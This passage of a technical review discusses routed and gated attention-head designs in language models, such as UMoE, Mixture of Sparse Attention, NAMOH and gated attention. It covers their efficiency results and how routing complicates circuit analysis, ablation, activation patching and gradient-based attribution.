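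Tripathi and Kumar also measured the speed of prefill, the processing of a prompt before the model writes its first new token. The full method was 1.15 times as fast as the dense model on prompts of 2,000 tokens and 1.67 to 1.80 times as fast on prompts of 4,000 to about a million tokens. The longer-prompt speedups are close to 1.78, the ratio of 16 heads to 9. Writing new tokens should speed up less, because every group still has an active head and the model must still read the whole cache. The models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and none of the quality tests covers long texts.

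The comparison is also limited because Tripathi and Kumar tried only one model size and didn't train a dense model with nine query heads as a control. In addition, the routed model's output matrix has fewer parameters because it takes 10 slots instead of 16.

They report no interpretability test. They use routing because rare or content-bearing words may need specialised heads while punctuation often does not, but they don't show which heads ran for which tokens. Their design also gives every token the same number of heads, including punctuation.

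The prediction test would be unusually easy to run on Grouped Query Experts. Each layer makes eight choices between two heads, and the load-balancing loss pushes each choice towards an even split, so always guessing the same head would be right about half the time. If the router is a single matrix, as is usual, each choice also depends on only one direction in the residual stream. Researchers would first want to know how different the two heads are, because if their attention patterns were nearly the same, even a perfectly predictable choice between them would be uninteresting. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) sets out a suitable method for Llama-3.1-8B. It compares the similarity of query heads within a group with their similarity across groups, using randomly shuffled groups as a baseline.

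### Experts shared by attention and feed-forward layers

Yang and colleagues built UMoE, the design for which they retrained SwitchHead as a baseline, on a change in the order of multiplication. Let a_i be the row of attention weights that head i gives to a destination token. Then

$$\left(a_iXW_V^i\right)W_O^i=\left(a_iX\right)\left(W_V^iW_O^i\right)$$

On the left, the head extracts a value from each token and averages the values. On the right, it averages the tokens' full vectors and then applies both matrices to the result. The outputs are identical. But the right-hand side looks like a feed-forward network, in which one vector goes in and two matrices act on it in turn. A feed-forward network also has a nonlinear function between its matrices, and once Yang and colleagues added one here, the same expert could work in both types of layer. In a feed-forward layer it receives the token's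 own vector, and in an attention layer it receives a weighted average of the vectors that the token attends to:

$$y_t=\sum_{i\in S_t}p_{t,i}\,E_i\!\left(a_{t,i}X\right)$$

Here S_t is the set of experts that the router selects for token t, p_{t,i} is the router's probability for expert i, and E_i is that expert. Attention and feed-forward layers have separate routers, so a token can use different experts in each.

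Each expert also needs its own attention pattern. The experts in a layer share one key matrix and one main query matrix, and each adds a small correction to the query. In the smaller of Yang and colleagues' two models, this correction passes through only 16 numbers, while the query has 512. The experts can therefore differ more in what they do with the average than in where they attend.

The table shows perplexity on educational web text. The smaller routed models have about 540 million parameters, and the larger ones have 3.6 to 3.8 billion.

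| Model | Perplexity, smaller | MACs, smaller | Perplexity, larger | MACs, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 25.79 | 525G | 17.53 | 4.59T |
| Routed feed-forward layers | 21.19 | 530G | 16.09 | 4.61T |
| Routed feed-forward layers, more active experts | 20.80 | 617G | – | – |
| UMoE, attention layers only | 20.81 | 611G | 16.03 | 4.73T |
| UMoE, shared experts | 20.44 | 616G | 15.95 | 4.75T |

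Both SwitchHead and Mixture of Attention Heads performed worse than routed feed-forward layers in these experiments. UMoE's routed attention matched those layers at the same amount of computation, and sharing the experts improved results slightly further. In shorter runs of the smaller model, Yang and colleagues kept 20 experts active per token and moved them from the feed-forward layers to the attention layers. Perplexity fell from 22.82 with four attention experts to 21.75 with all 20 in attention, but this required more computation because each attention expert averages the tokens again.

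The nonlinear function is important for these results, since removing it raised perplexity from 22.82 to 24.43. But the function also takes away one of the most useful properties of an ordinary head, which is that researchers can calculate each source token's contribution separately and add the contributions up. In UMoE, the expert transforms the average as a whole, so what "Paris" contributes depends on which other tokens are in the average. Researchers therefore have no fixed value-output circuit to turn into a table of which words a head copies.

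The UMoE paper does include some interpretability evidence. Yang and colleagues listed the tokens that the last layer's attention and feed-forward routers most often send to four of the shared experts. Expert 3 gets words such as "each", "this" and "every" from both routers. Expert 46 gets "the" and "our" in attention, and "a", "his" and "my" in the feed-forward layer. (The paper calls these demonstrative pronouns, but they are articles and possessives.) Expert 10 gets "film", "video" and "lab" in attention, and "font", "ISBN" and "DNS" in the feed-forward layer. Expert 64 gets punctuation in attention, and adverbs of degree such as "very" and "extremely" in the feed-forward layer.

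Yang and colleagues suggest that expert 64 has more than one specialisation, which could use parameters efficiently or create conflicts within the expert. The lists alone aren't enough to tell whether it does, because in the attention layer they show the destination token, while the expert processes an average of the tokens that the destination token attends to. At a full stop, expert 64 might be processing an average dominated by the sentence's adjectives, which would be closer to what it does with "very" than the lists suggest. Conversely, expert 3 might do unrelated things in the two layers even though its lists match. A description of a shared expert therefore has to cover two routers and two kinds of input.

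The separate routers would make an ablation test more precise here than in most models. Researchers could switch off expert 64 in the attention layer but leave it on in the feed-forward layer, then do the reverse and compare the errors. Yang and colleagues did not remove any individual experts.

They also examined attention patterns in the larger model for two questions, one about who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and one about the capital of Japan. For the last token of each prompt, they ranked the experts by router score and plotted the patterns of the top eight. The highest-ranked experts attended to relevant words such as "who wrote", "Japan" and "capital", while the lower-ranked ones tended to attend to the first token. The model runs only four attention experts per token, so half of the plotted patterns come from experts it did not use. The patterns suggest that the router picks experts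 whose attention is useful, but the evidence is only two prompts, which Yang and colleagues judged by eye.

The experts attended little to the answers, even though both prompts contained them. The model also answered correctly when Yang and colleagues removed the sentence with the answer. They infer that attention gathers the words of the question, and that the expert's matrices then supply the answer from what the model learned in training. An ablation could check this too. If they are right, removing the top experts should make the answer worse even when the prompt doesn't contain it.

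### Heads that choose their tokens

In Piękos, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Mixture of Sparse Attention*, the choice runs the other way. Each head scores all T tokens in the text and keeps the k with the highest scores. It computes queries, keys and values only for those tokens, which attend only to one another. With w_r as the head's router vector and σ as the sigmoid function,

$$r_t=\sigma(x_tw_r),\qquad I=\text{the }k\text{ tokens with the highest }r_t$$

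$$y_t=\begin{cases}r_t\displaystyle\sum_{j\in I,\;j\le t}A_{tj}\,x_jW_VW_O & \text{if }t\in I\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The head can't read from or write to a token outside I. Every head gets exactly k tokens, so the design needs no load-balancing loss. However, the number of heads per token varies, and some tokens may get none of these heads. In the main experiments, each head always keeps the first token of the text.

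Counting multiplications and additions separately, the costs of one head are

$$\text{dense: }\;8\,d_{\text{model}}d_{\text{head}}T+4\,d_{\text{head}}T^2$$

$$\text{sparse: }\;8\,d_{\text{model}}d_{\text{head}}k+4\,d_{\text{head}}k^2+2\,d_{\text{model}}T+d_{\text{head}}k$$

In a sparse head, only the scoring of tokens, which takes 2·d_model·T operations, depends on the length of the text, T. With 1,024 tokens, residual vectors of 1,024 numbers and heads of width 64, a dense head takes about 805 million operations, while a sparse head that keeps 32 tokens takes about 19 million. One of the models has nine dense heads per layer, and removing five of them frees enough computation for 210 sparse ones.

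Piękos and colleagues kept four dense heads in each layer, used the rest of the attention computation for sparse heads, and compared these models with dense models that use the same amount of computation.

| Dense model's parameters | Dense perplexity | Best perplexity with sparse heads | Parameters with sparse heads | Tokens per sparse head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28M | 22.46 | 16.39 | 423M | 16 |
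| 113M | 16.01 | 12.85 | 1B | 16 |
| 210M | 13.95 | 11.06 | 1.2B | 32 |
| 516M | 12.20 | 10.58 | 943M | 256 |

The largest improvement, 27%, comes from a model with 15 times as many parameters as its dense counterpart. At similar parameter counts, the difference nearly disappears. A model with sparse heads and 442 million parameters had a perplexity of 12.16, against 12.20 for the dense model with 516 million. Without their dense heads, the sparse models did worse than the dense models at every size except the largest.

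Sparse heads can also save memory. Piękos and colleagues matched the perplexity of their largest dense model, instead of its computation, after replacing its 16 heads per layer with 4 dense and 16 sparse ones. This cut the number of stored keys and values by about 70% and the time per training step by 13%.

The serious problem is that a head's choice of tokens depends on later text. Suppose a head keeps two tokens, currently "Paris" and "is". If "Berlin" comes later and scores higher than "is", the head drops "is", which changes the vector from which the model predicts the word after "is". Later tokens don't exist yet when the model is writing new text, so, as Fu and colleagues point out, the routing would have to change before the model could generate text in the usual way. Their design, NAMOH, avoids the problem because it selects each token's heads using only that token's vector.

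This dependence may also make the perplexity figures look better than they should. Whether a head keeps a token carries some information about the tokens that follow, and a model with hundreds of such heads per layer could learn to use it to predict them. That might help explain why the largest sparse model scored below the dense one on five of six benchmarks despite having much lower perplexity. Piękos and colleagues offer two other explanations, that experts specialise too much and that sparse attention works poorly on short texts. Measuring perplexity again with a router that uses only earlier tokens would show how much the later ones contribute.

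A head's list of chosen tokens helps with interpretability because it limits what the head can do. In the best version of the smallest model, a sparse head keeps 16 of 1,024 tokens, which leaves at most 136 pairs of source and destination tokens, compared with 524,800 for a dense head. If a date is missing from a head's list, researchers know without an ablation that the head moved no information directly from that date. But this model has 505 sparse heads in each of its six layers, so a single text produces 3,030 lists. Each layer also has four dense heads, which can carry information between any tokens that the sparse heads leave out.

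Inferring what a head does from the tokens it keeps is harder, because it must keep a fixed number of tokens even when none suit it. A head for dates would still pick 16 tokens from a text without dates. The scores help, since each one depends only on its own token and also sets the strength of the head's output at that token. A low score suggests that the head kept the token only to reach the required number.

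Piękos and colleagues suggest that specialised heads explain part of the improvement, but they report no interpretability test and no examples of the tokens that heads choose. On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, the sparse models did worse than the dense ones at every size. These results suggest that the tokens a head chooses in long texts may not show which ones it would choose in short texts. Most BLiMP sentences have no more than ten tokens, and each head keeps at least two. In training, the heads of the smallest model kept fewer than 2% of the tokens, so on a ten-token sentence they have to process words they would normally have left out.

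## How token-wise selection changes the computation graph

To find a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are components such as heads and feed-forward layers, and an edge connects each component to every later one that can read its output from the residual stream. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 small at around 10,000. That model is dense, so its graph is the same for every text and only the strength of the edges varies. In a routed model, a head can be on at one token and off at the next, so the graph depends on the text.

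### What remains of a skipped head

If the router skips head 5 at "Paris", the layer drops the row for "Paris" from that head's attention pattern, so head 5 writes nothing there. In most designs, the layer still computes a key and a value for "Paris" that head 5 can use, so the column for "Paris" as a source token stays. If the router selects head 5 at a later word, that word can read from "Paris" through it. Head 5 may therefore have moved information out of "Paris" even if a log shows that it was off there.

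Tripathi and Kumar compare routed designs by what they select, what happens to the keys and values, and whether the selection respects the groups in grouped-query attention. The table below makes a similar comparison and adds the number of possible selections for one token in one layer.

| Design | What the router selects | Which token decides | What always runs | Possible selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
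| Dense attention | Nothing | – | Every head | 1 |
| Mixture of Attention Heads, big model | 16 of 32 heads | Destination | One shared key and value per token | 601,080,390 |
| JetMoE-8B | 2 of 8 bundles of 16 heads | Destination | 16 shared sets of keys and values | 28 |
| SwitchHead, two heads | 2 of 5 value experts and 2 of 5 output experts in each head | Source for values, destination for outputs | All queries, keys and attention patterns | 10,000 |
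| Mixture-of-Head attention, converted LLaMA3-8B | 8 of 16 routed heads | Destination | 16 shared heads, all keys and values | 12,870 |
| Grouped Query Experts | 1 of 2 query heads in each of 8 groups | Destination | One shared head, all keys and values | 256 |
| NAMOH | 8 of 32 heads | Each token, as both source and destination | No heads in the basic version | 10,518,300 |
| Mixture of Sparse Attention | A fixed number of tokens for each head | All tokens compete | Four dense heads | Any combination of sparse heads |

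NAMOH and Mixture of Sparse Attention are exceptions to the rule about "Paris", because in these designs a head that is off at a token has neither a row nor a column for that token in its attention matrix.

The large differences in the last column come from how the choices combine. There are 601,080,390 ways to choose 16 heads out of 32, while eight separate choices between two heads give only 2⁸ = 256. The counts multiply from layer to layer, so even JetMoE-8B's 28 selections allow about 5 × 10³⁴ routes through its 24 attention layers. That is far more than the number of tokens it trained on, so training used only a tiny fraction of the routes, and most of what the model learned must work on many of them.

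A researcher tracing a single circuit has far fewer cases to consider. If the circuit contains three routed heads, each at one position, those heads have eight combinations of on and off. The other heads matter only if they influence those three or affect the answer in some other way.

### The router as an extra path of influence

Elhage and colleagues described how an earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Routing adds another path, because the earlier head can change the router's score for the later head, which affects whether the later head runs and what gate weight it gets.

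With a linear router, this influence is easy to write down. Let a be the earlier head, b the later one, and w_b the column of the router matrix that produces b's score. Leaving aside the normalisation that most models apply before each layer, head a directly adds

$$\Delta s_{t,b}=g_{t,a}\sum_j A^{a}_{tj}\;x_j\,W_V^{a}W_O^{a}\,w_b$$

to b's score at token t. The product of the two matrices and w_b is a single vector. Its dot product with a source token's vector shows how far attending to that token through head a would raise b's score. Influence through queries is harder to read, because its effect depends on the keys of all the tokens that b could attend to.

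Researchers could also look for such connections in the weights alone. Yamagiwa and colleagues do this for queries, keys and values by measuring how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads. In a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, the overlap with the keys was large only between two previous-token heads and the strongest induction head. For a router, the equivalent would be the share of w_b's squared length that lies in the directions head a can write to. In a model with GPT-2 small's dimensions, a head writes to 64 of 768 directions, so a random w_b would score about 0.08. A much higher score would suggest that head a helps control whether head b runs.

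Top-k selection also creates indirect connections between heads. Head a can switch head b off without changing b's score, by raising a third head's score above it. If the gate weights come from a softmax, a can also weaken b by raising the score of another selected head. The simplest way to draw this is to give the router its own node, with edges from every earlier component and to every head it can select. SwitchHead needs two such nodes per head, because it routes the source and destination sides separately.

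An experiment on feed-forward experts shows that changing router scores alone can have large effects. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model with 48 layers and 128 experts per layer. On Python code in which a colon introduces a data type, they raised the router scores of experts that the model normally favours for colons in clock times, boosting one expert in each of 32 layers. The share of digits in the model's continuation rose from 9% to 79%, while the same boost to randomly chosen experts gave 2%.

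This shows what the router path can do under intervention, but not how much the model relies on it in ordinary use. The boost was also strong, raising the gate weight to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert that the router naturally ranks first. In a related experiment on religious vocabulary, Athmaram and colleagues set the weights directly. At a weight of 0.42, the experts associated with religion still made religious words about 3.5 times as likely as normal, but at 0.125 the effect disappeared.

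### An induction circuit through two routed layers

Take the earlier example of an induction circuit, which continues A B C A B with C. Suppose that the previous-token head is in layer 1, the induction head is in layer 2, and routers in both layers select heads by destination. In a dense model both heads run at all five positions. In the routed model, the circuit works only if the routers make two particular selections:

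1. At position 3, the first C, layer 1 must select the previous-token head, which records in C's vector that B came before it.
2. At position 5, the second B, layer 2 must select the induction head, which searches for that record and copies C.

The induction head can be off at position 3, because its key and value for C exist anyway. In NAMOH, it would have to be on there too, and the previous-token head would have to be on at position 2 to read the first B, so the circuit would need four selections. If each head ran at a random quarter of positions, two needed selections would both happen one time in 16, and four would all happen one time in 256. Trained routers don't select at random, but the comparison shows how much more coordination NAMOH needs.

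A failed selection is easy to see in the router's log. If layer 1 skips the previous-token head at position 3, the induction head runs at position 5 but has no record to match. If layer 2 skips the induction head, the record exists but that head doesn't use it. In a dense model, researchers would have to examine attention patterns and patch activations to tell such failures apart.

It is harder to explain why layer 2 would select the induction head at the second B, because the router's only input is the vector at that position and the search for an earlier B hasn't happened yet. The router could select the induction head for nearly every token, or the head could be a shared one that always runs. Otherwise, something in layer 1 has to signal that B is a repeat. A duplicate-token head could do this by attending from the second B to the first. GPT-2 small has heads of this kind, according to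 the labels that Yamagiwa and colleagues use. The routed circuit would then have three heads, and the duplicate-token head might act only through the router. Researchers could test this prediction in a small model with routed heads.

Such a head would also complicate activation patching. A standard test replaces the first B with another token, giving A D C A B, and checks whether the model still predicts C. The replacement removes the record that the induction head attends to, but it also removes the sign that B is a repeat, so the router may switch the induction head off. Either change could lower the probability of C. Repeating the test with the router's original selection at position 5 would separate the two effects.

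### Three kinds of ablation

The same problem arises when researchers remove a head. Suppose a router scores four heads 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0 and selects the top two. A softmax over the selected scores gives gate weights of 0.622 for head 1 and 0.378 for head 2. If head 2 is unavailable, the router selects head 3 instead, and the weights become 0.646 for head 1 and 0.354 for head 3.

Suppose that heads 1, 2 and 3 would raise the score of the correct next word by 1, 4 and 3 points at full strength. The original layer adds 0.622 × 1 + 0.378 × 4 = 2.13 points. Setting head 2's output to zero with everything else fixed reduces this to 0.62, a loss of 1.51. Removing head 2 and letting the router replace it with head 3 gives 0.646 × 1 + 0.354 × 3 = 1.71, a loss of only 0.42. Both losses are correct, but the first measures head 2's contribution with the routing fixed, while the second includes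 the router's compensation for its removal.

Zeroing head 2 with the routing frozen shows how much the head contributed to the computation in the original run. Researchers record the selections and gate weights from that run and reuse them in this layer and all later ones. This is the closest equivalent of ordinary ablation in a dense model, and the best test of a description such as "this head supplies the date". It leaves out any effect the head had by influencing later routers.

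Removing a head and allowing rerouting shows how replaceable the head is. The router in the same layer can select a substitute, while later routers keep their original selections. A small drop in score may mean that head 2 did little or that head 3 can replace it. The frozen version distinguishes the two: if zeroing head 2 without rerouting lowers the score by 1.51 points, head 2 clearly contributed.

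Letting the later routers respond as well shows what the whole model would do without the head. This is the result to use when deciding whether to delete a head permanently, but it is the hardest to explain because the change may come from heads several layers away. Researchers can also zero head 2 without replacing it and let only the later routers respond. Subtracting the result with all routing frozen then gives the extra effect of the later routers' changes.

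The measured effect of removing a head can depend on how the software removes it. If a program deletes head 2 and rescales the remaining weight without choosing a substitute, head 1's weight rises from 0.622 to 1, so the measurement also includes the effect of strengthening head 1. Replacing a head with its average output is also ambiguous, because the average can be taken over all tokens or only over the tokens where the head runs. If the head runs on a quarter of tokens, the first average is a quarter of the second.

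Activation patching has a similar problem. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) points out that the model may send two paired prompts to different experts, which leaves no matching values inside the layer to compare. If head 2 runs on one prompt and head 3 on the other, the second run has no head 2 output to patch into the first. Researchers can patch in zero, run head 2 on the second prompt anyway, or patch the whole layer's output. The last option always works because the layer still adds a single vector to the residual stream.

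### How much of an effect passes through routers

Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, measured the share of a disturbance that passes through routing. The main model, OLMoE-1B-7B, has 16 layers with 64 feed-forward experts each and runs eight of them per token. Gu simulated storing the attention layers' keys and values at 4-bit precision, which slightly worsens the model's predictions, and compared four runs. They combined either normal or disturbed computation with the expert selections and weights from either the normal or the disturbed run. If L is the prediction error, with the computation written first and the routing second, the share that passes through routing is

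$$\frac{L(\text{disturbed},\text{disturbed})-L(\text{disturbed},\text{normal})}{L(\text{disturbed},\text{disturbed})-L(\text{normal},\text{normal})}$$

The share averaged about 31% over five repetitions and was 23% in a separate repetition for which Gu reports the full breakdown. In that breakdown, the disturbed routing added 0.0175 to the error when the rest of the computation was also disturbed, but only 0.0092 when the rest was normal. The effect of a routing change therefore depends on what else has changed, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere.

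Gu also found that 55% of the damage from routing fell on tokens whose selection had changed only in layers before the one from which Gu read the predictions. Checking the router in only one layer would miss this. *RouteVerify* (2026) similarly reports that, in all nine model checkpoints, swapping the routing in every layer had a larger effect than swapping it in a single layer. But the effects were not specific to the paired text that supplied the new routing, so they don't show what information the routing carried.

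The four-run method would work just as well if the disturbance were the removal of a head. The 31% figure may not carry over, because low-precision storage disturbs every attention layer a little, while an ablation removes one component completely. In Gu's experiment, changed selections improved some predictions and worsened others, and the two effects nearly cancelled in the average. A study of routed heads should therefore report how the effect varies between tokens as well as the mean.

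### The jump at the selection boundary

Ablating every component, or every edge, takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which estimates what would happen if an edge carried its value from a different prompt. For an edge with value e, a replacement value e′ and a measure of performance M, the estimate is

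$$M(e')-M(e)\approx(e'-e)^{\top}\,\nabla_e M$$

According to *Beyond Patching*, this replaces a separate run for every edge with a small, fixed number of runs. The estimate assumes that M changes linearly between e and e′. This is often inaccurate even in a dense model, where the output changes smoothly, and a router can make the output change abruptly.

In the example with four heads, suppose that head 2's score falls gradually from 1.5 to 1.4, where it ties with head 3's. The output falls gradually too, from 2.13 to 2.06. If head 2's score falls any further, the router replaces head 2 with head 3, and the output drops at once to 1.71. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives the gradient for a selected expert's score as the expert's gate weight times the difference between the expert's output and the layer's output, which here is 0.378 × (4 − 2.13) = 0.71. This correctly predicts that the output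 falls by 0.07 as the score falls by 0.1 to the tie, but it doesn't account for the further drop of 0.35 when the router switches heads.

The gradient for head 3's score is zero because head 3 doesn't run. Yet raising that score by slightly more than 0.1 would cause head 3 to be selected and lower the output by 0.38. Some designs, such as Mixture-of-Head attention, do give skipped heads' scores a gradient, but that gradient doesn't reflect what a skipped head would output if it ran.

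Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe how each possible selection has its own region of input vectors, and how the layer's output varies smoothly within a region but can jump at its borders. They proved that ties between just two experts account for nearly all of the space close to a border, and that a vector drifting at random will almost certainly leave its region through such a tie. So when a small change to the vector alters the selection, it usually swaps one expert for another, which makes the jumps easier to study than one would expect from the number of possible selections.

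They also showed how to remove the jumps, by letting experts just below the cut-off run with small weights that fade to zero. Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 35.52 to 34.35, with an average of 2.5 active experts instead of 2. When they phased the smoothing out during training and finished with an ordinary top-2 router, perplexity was still lower than the original, at 34.62. These were feed-forward experts, but the same method could apply to routed heads. It would make gradients more reliable near a tie, though some tokens would have more active heads to explain.

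In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much the jumps matter for integrated gradients. This method moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one, adds up the gradients along the way, and divides the change in the output among the input tokens. With enough steps, the parts should add up to the whole change. But in OLMoE-1B-7B, the typical unexplained remainder was 56% of the change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the experts the model had selected for the real input and let only their gate weights vary, the remainder fell steadily, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200.

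Freezing the selection gives cleaner numbers, but they show only which words mattered given the experts that ran, not how those words led the router to choose those experts. An attribution with a large remainder can still be useful. When selection was recomputed at each step, deleting the tokens that Nguyen's method ranked highest damaged 91% of predictions more than deleting tokens in random order did.

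One way to study the missing part is to explain the selection separately. The gap between a head's score and the score it must exceed to be selected varies continuously, so gradients can show which earlier components widen or narrow it. *RouterInterp* takes a related approach to feed-forward experts, ranking features of the text by the estimated effect of removing each one on whether the router selects an expert. A narrow gap also shows where a selection is fragile, but not whether changing it would do harm. In Gu's experiment, the gap predicted fairly well whether a selection would change, but was no better than chance at predicting whether the change would do harm.

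### How published circuit work handles routing

The closest published work concerns feed-forward experts, and it treats the router in several ways. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) builds attribution graphs for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which estimate how much each active neuron influences a particular prediction, directly or through other neurons. Each layer of this model has 128 routed experts, eight of which run per token, and a shared expert that always runs.

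Over 23 short prompts, the influence within a layer was highly concentrated. Its Gini index, which is 0 when all experts have equal influence and close to 1 when a single expert has nearly all of it, averaged 0.92. An even spread over the eight active experts would have given 0.62. Among the routed experts, the top two held more than half of the influence. If routed heads behaved the same way, researchers could ignore most of the selected heads as well as the skipped ones.

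But the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts combined in most layers, and in the last five layers no routed neurons survived the pruning of the graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the routed experts may matter less there, or that there may be a problem with how attribution graphs are set up. They don't say how they treated the router in the graphs. If the graphs contain only the neurons that ran, they leave out any influence an earlier neuron had by changing which experts were selected, which could make routed experts look less important than they are.

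*The Router Already Knows* (2026) takes the model's selection as given and trains a separate interpretable approximation of each expert to predict its output whenever the router selects it. This can explain what an expert does once it runs, but not why the router selected it. *What Gets Activated* (2026) instead changes an expert's routing score and compares the result with an unmodified run. Where gate weights must sum to one, lowering one expert's score also raises the other experts' weights, so the measured effect isn't due to that expert alone.

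*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) uses forced substitution with later routers left free, and it also shows why routing labels need a causal check. In one set of its models, the routers were trained on labels for which expert to use and matched every label, but the models scored only 0.37 out of 1 on a test that forced expert choices and checked the resulting actions. A router can therefore follow a clear rule even if the experts don't do what the rule suggests.

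### Fewer connections, but more graphs

For a single prediction, a routed model can have a much smaller graph than a dense one. In a dense model with 32 heads per layer, each with its own keys and values, two consecutive layers have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of heads for each of the query, key and value paths. That makes 3,072 connections for one source token and one destination token. If every token instead selects 16 of the 32 heads in each layer, each path has 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, which makes 768 connections. The router adds 512 more, from the 16 active heads in the earlier layer to the 32 router scores in the later one, for a total of 1,280, or about 42% of the dense number.

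A skipped head contributes exactly zero at the destination token, so its connections there are certain to be absent. Researchers can see this in the log without running an ablation. In a dense model, a head may do almost nothing at a token, but researchers have to measure its output to find out, and even a small output can matter if later layers amplify it. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) also supports the idea that routing can keep circuits small, showing that such models can store facts in sparse circuits specific to each task.

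The comparison becomes less favourable to the routed model over many prompts. Suppose a dense model uses one head to copy names, while a routed model uses head 3 for some names and head 7 for others. The routed model has only one copying head to examine for each prompt, but a description of the whole task must include both heads and the rule for choosing between them. If that rule depends on several earlier heads, they belong in the circuit as well. If the router scores heads 3 and 7 almost equally for many names, a small change in wording can change the circuit without changing the model's answer.

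For a routed model, the circuit-size test set out earlier therefore needs both the average number of components per prompt, including those that act through a router, and the number of different components across all prompts. A model that uses ten heads per prompt and forty across the whole test set could be easier to follow on any one prompt than a dense model with a fixed circuit of twenty heads, but harder to describe as a whole.

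## Gated attention and directional routing: adjusting heads without skipping them

The designs described so far run only some heads for each token. Gated attention and directional routing run every head for every token and adjust each head's output. Gated attention multiplies the output by numbers between zero and one, and several large released models use it. Directional routing removes particular components from the output. It comes from a single researcher's experiment, but that experiment includes more ablations of a trained model than any of the work on routed heads described so far.

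### A gate on every head

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of gating. The best one puts a sigmoid gate between a head's weighted average of the values and its output matrix. For destination token t,

$$y_t=\sum_{h}\big(\sigma(x_tW_g^h)\odot(A_hV_h)_t\big)\,W_O^h$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the headwise version, the gate is one number per head and token, like the g in the sum formula for routed heads. In the elementwise version, it has as many numbers as the head's output, 128 in these models. There is no top-k selection, and the heads don't compete, so all of them can be open or nearly closed at once.

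The two versions differ in how easy they are to interpret. A headwise gate leaves the value-output circuit unchanged except for its strength. An elementwise gate changes the circuit at every destination token:

$$W_V\,\mathrm{diag}(g_t)\,W_O=\sum_{k=1}^{128}g_{t,k}\,w_V^{k}\,w_O^{k}$$

Each term uses column k of the value matrix to read one number from the source token, and row k of the output matrix to write that number in one direction. The head therefore behaves like 128 tiny experts that share an attention pattern, and what it copies varies with the destination token, as in SwitchHead.

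The models in the table have 15 billion parameters and were trained on 400 billion tokens. They all route their feed-forward layers, but none routes its heads.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Elementwise, after attention | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Headwise, after attention | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Elementwise, same gate for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
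| Elementwise, on the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Elementwise, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| Elementwise, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |

The headwise gate adds only 1.6 million parameters and provides most of the improvement. Adding 16 query heads instead required 201 million extra parameters and lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the benefits of gating to the non-linear step it adds between the value and output matrices and to the sparsity of the gates, most of whose values are below 0.5. To test the effect of sparsity, they replaced the sigmoid with 0.5 + 0.5 × sigmoid, which keeps every gate value above 0.5. This version kept nearly half of the improvement in perplexity but almost none of the reduction in attention to the first token.

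The last row is harder to explain, because its gate is the same for every input but still gets about 40% of the gain. Such a gate multiplies each entry by a constant, and those constants could be built into the output matrix, so it adds no non-linearity and nothing that an ungated model couldn't represent. This conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that the gate probably helps by adding non-linearity. Unless that 40% is chance, some of the benefit of gating comes from easier training rather than from choosing when heads should contribute.

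A head with a gate value of 0.1 may contribute as much as an ordinary head, because the model learns larger outputs to compensate for low gate values. In a model whose gate values averaged 0.116, gating reduced the average size of the attention output from 0.71 to 0.05, which is close to its size in the ungated model. Researchers should therefore log the size of the gated output as well as the gate value.

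Gating may also account for some of what SwitchHead gained from routing. Qiu and colleagues trained a version with eight value experts per head, two of them active for each token, and it reached a perplexity of 5.870. A version with one value expert and a sigmoid gate, and so no routing, reached a lower perplexity of 5.808. But they tried experts only for keys and values, and Csordás and colleagues found that output experts provided most of SwitchHead's improvement.

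### Attention sinks

The fall in attention to the first token matters because that attention is usually misleading. Much of it is the surplus mentioned earlier. A head's softmax weights must add up to one, so the head puts the surplus on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Such a token is called an attention sink.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues show that a sink acts as a gate. If the sink's value is zero, the head's output is

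$$\sum_jA_{tj}v_j=(1-A_{t,\text{sink}})\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}}\tilde A_{tj}\,v_j$$

where Ã is the attention pattern rescaled to add up to one without the sink. A head that gives 80% of its weight to the sink, 14% to one word and 6% to another does the same as a head that splits its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between the words and has a gate of 0.2. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, shows the converse: putting a gate of 0.2 on a head is equivalent to adding an empty token that takes 80% of its attention.

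The weight on a sink depends on how well the other tokens match the query, so an induction head's output can drop to near zero because the current word has not occurred earlier. An explicit gate uses only the destination token's vector from before attention, so it has to get that information from an earlier layer, as does a router that selects whether to run an induction head. Fu, Zeng and colleagues note that gated heads could also use sinks.

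Sinks make attention patterns hard to read. In one layer of Qiu and colleagues' ungated model, the first token receives 83% of the attention on average, so it looks like the most important source in the text, but the heads may be doing very little. Sinks also distort comparisons between heads. If two heads each give 80% of their attention to the first token and the rest to entirely different words, their similarity would be 0.8 by the measure Jin and colleagues used for Mixture-of-Head attention, even though they extract nothing in common. If the heads used gates instead of sinks, their similarity would be zero.

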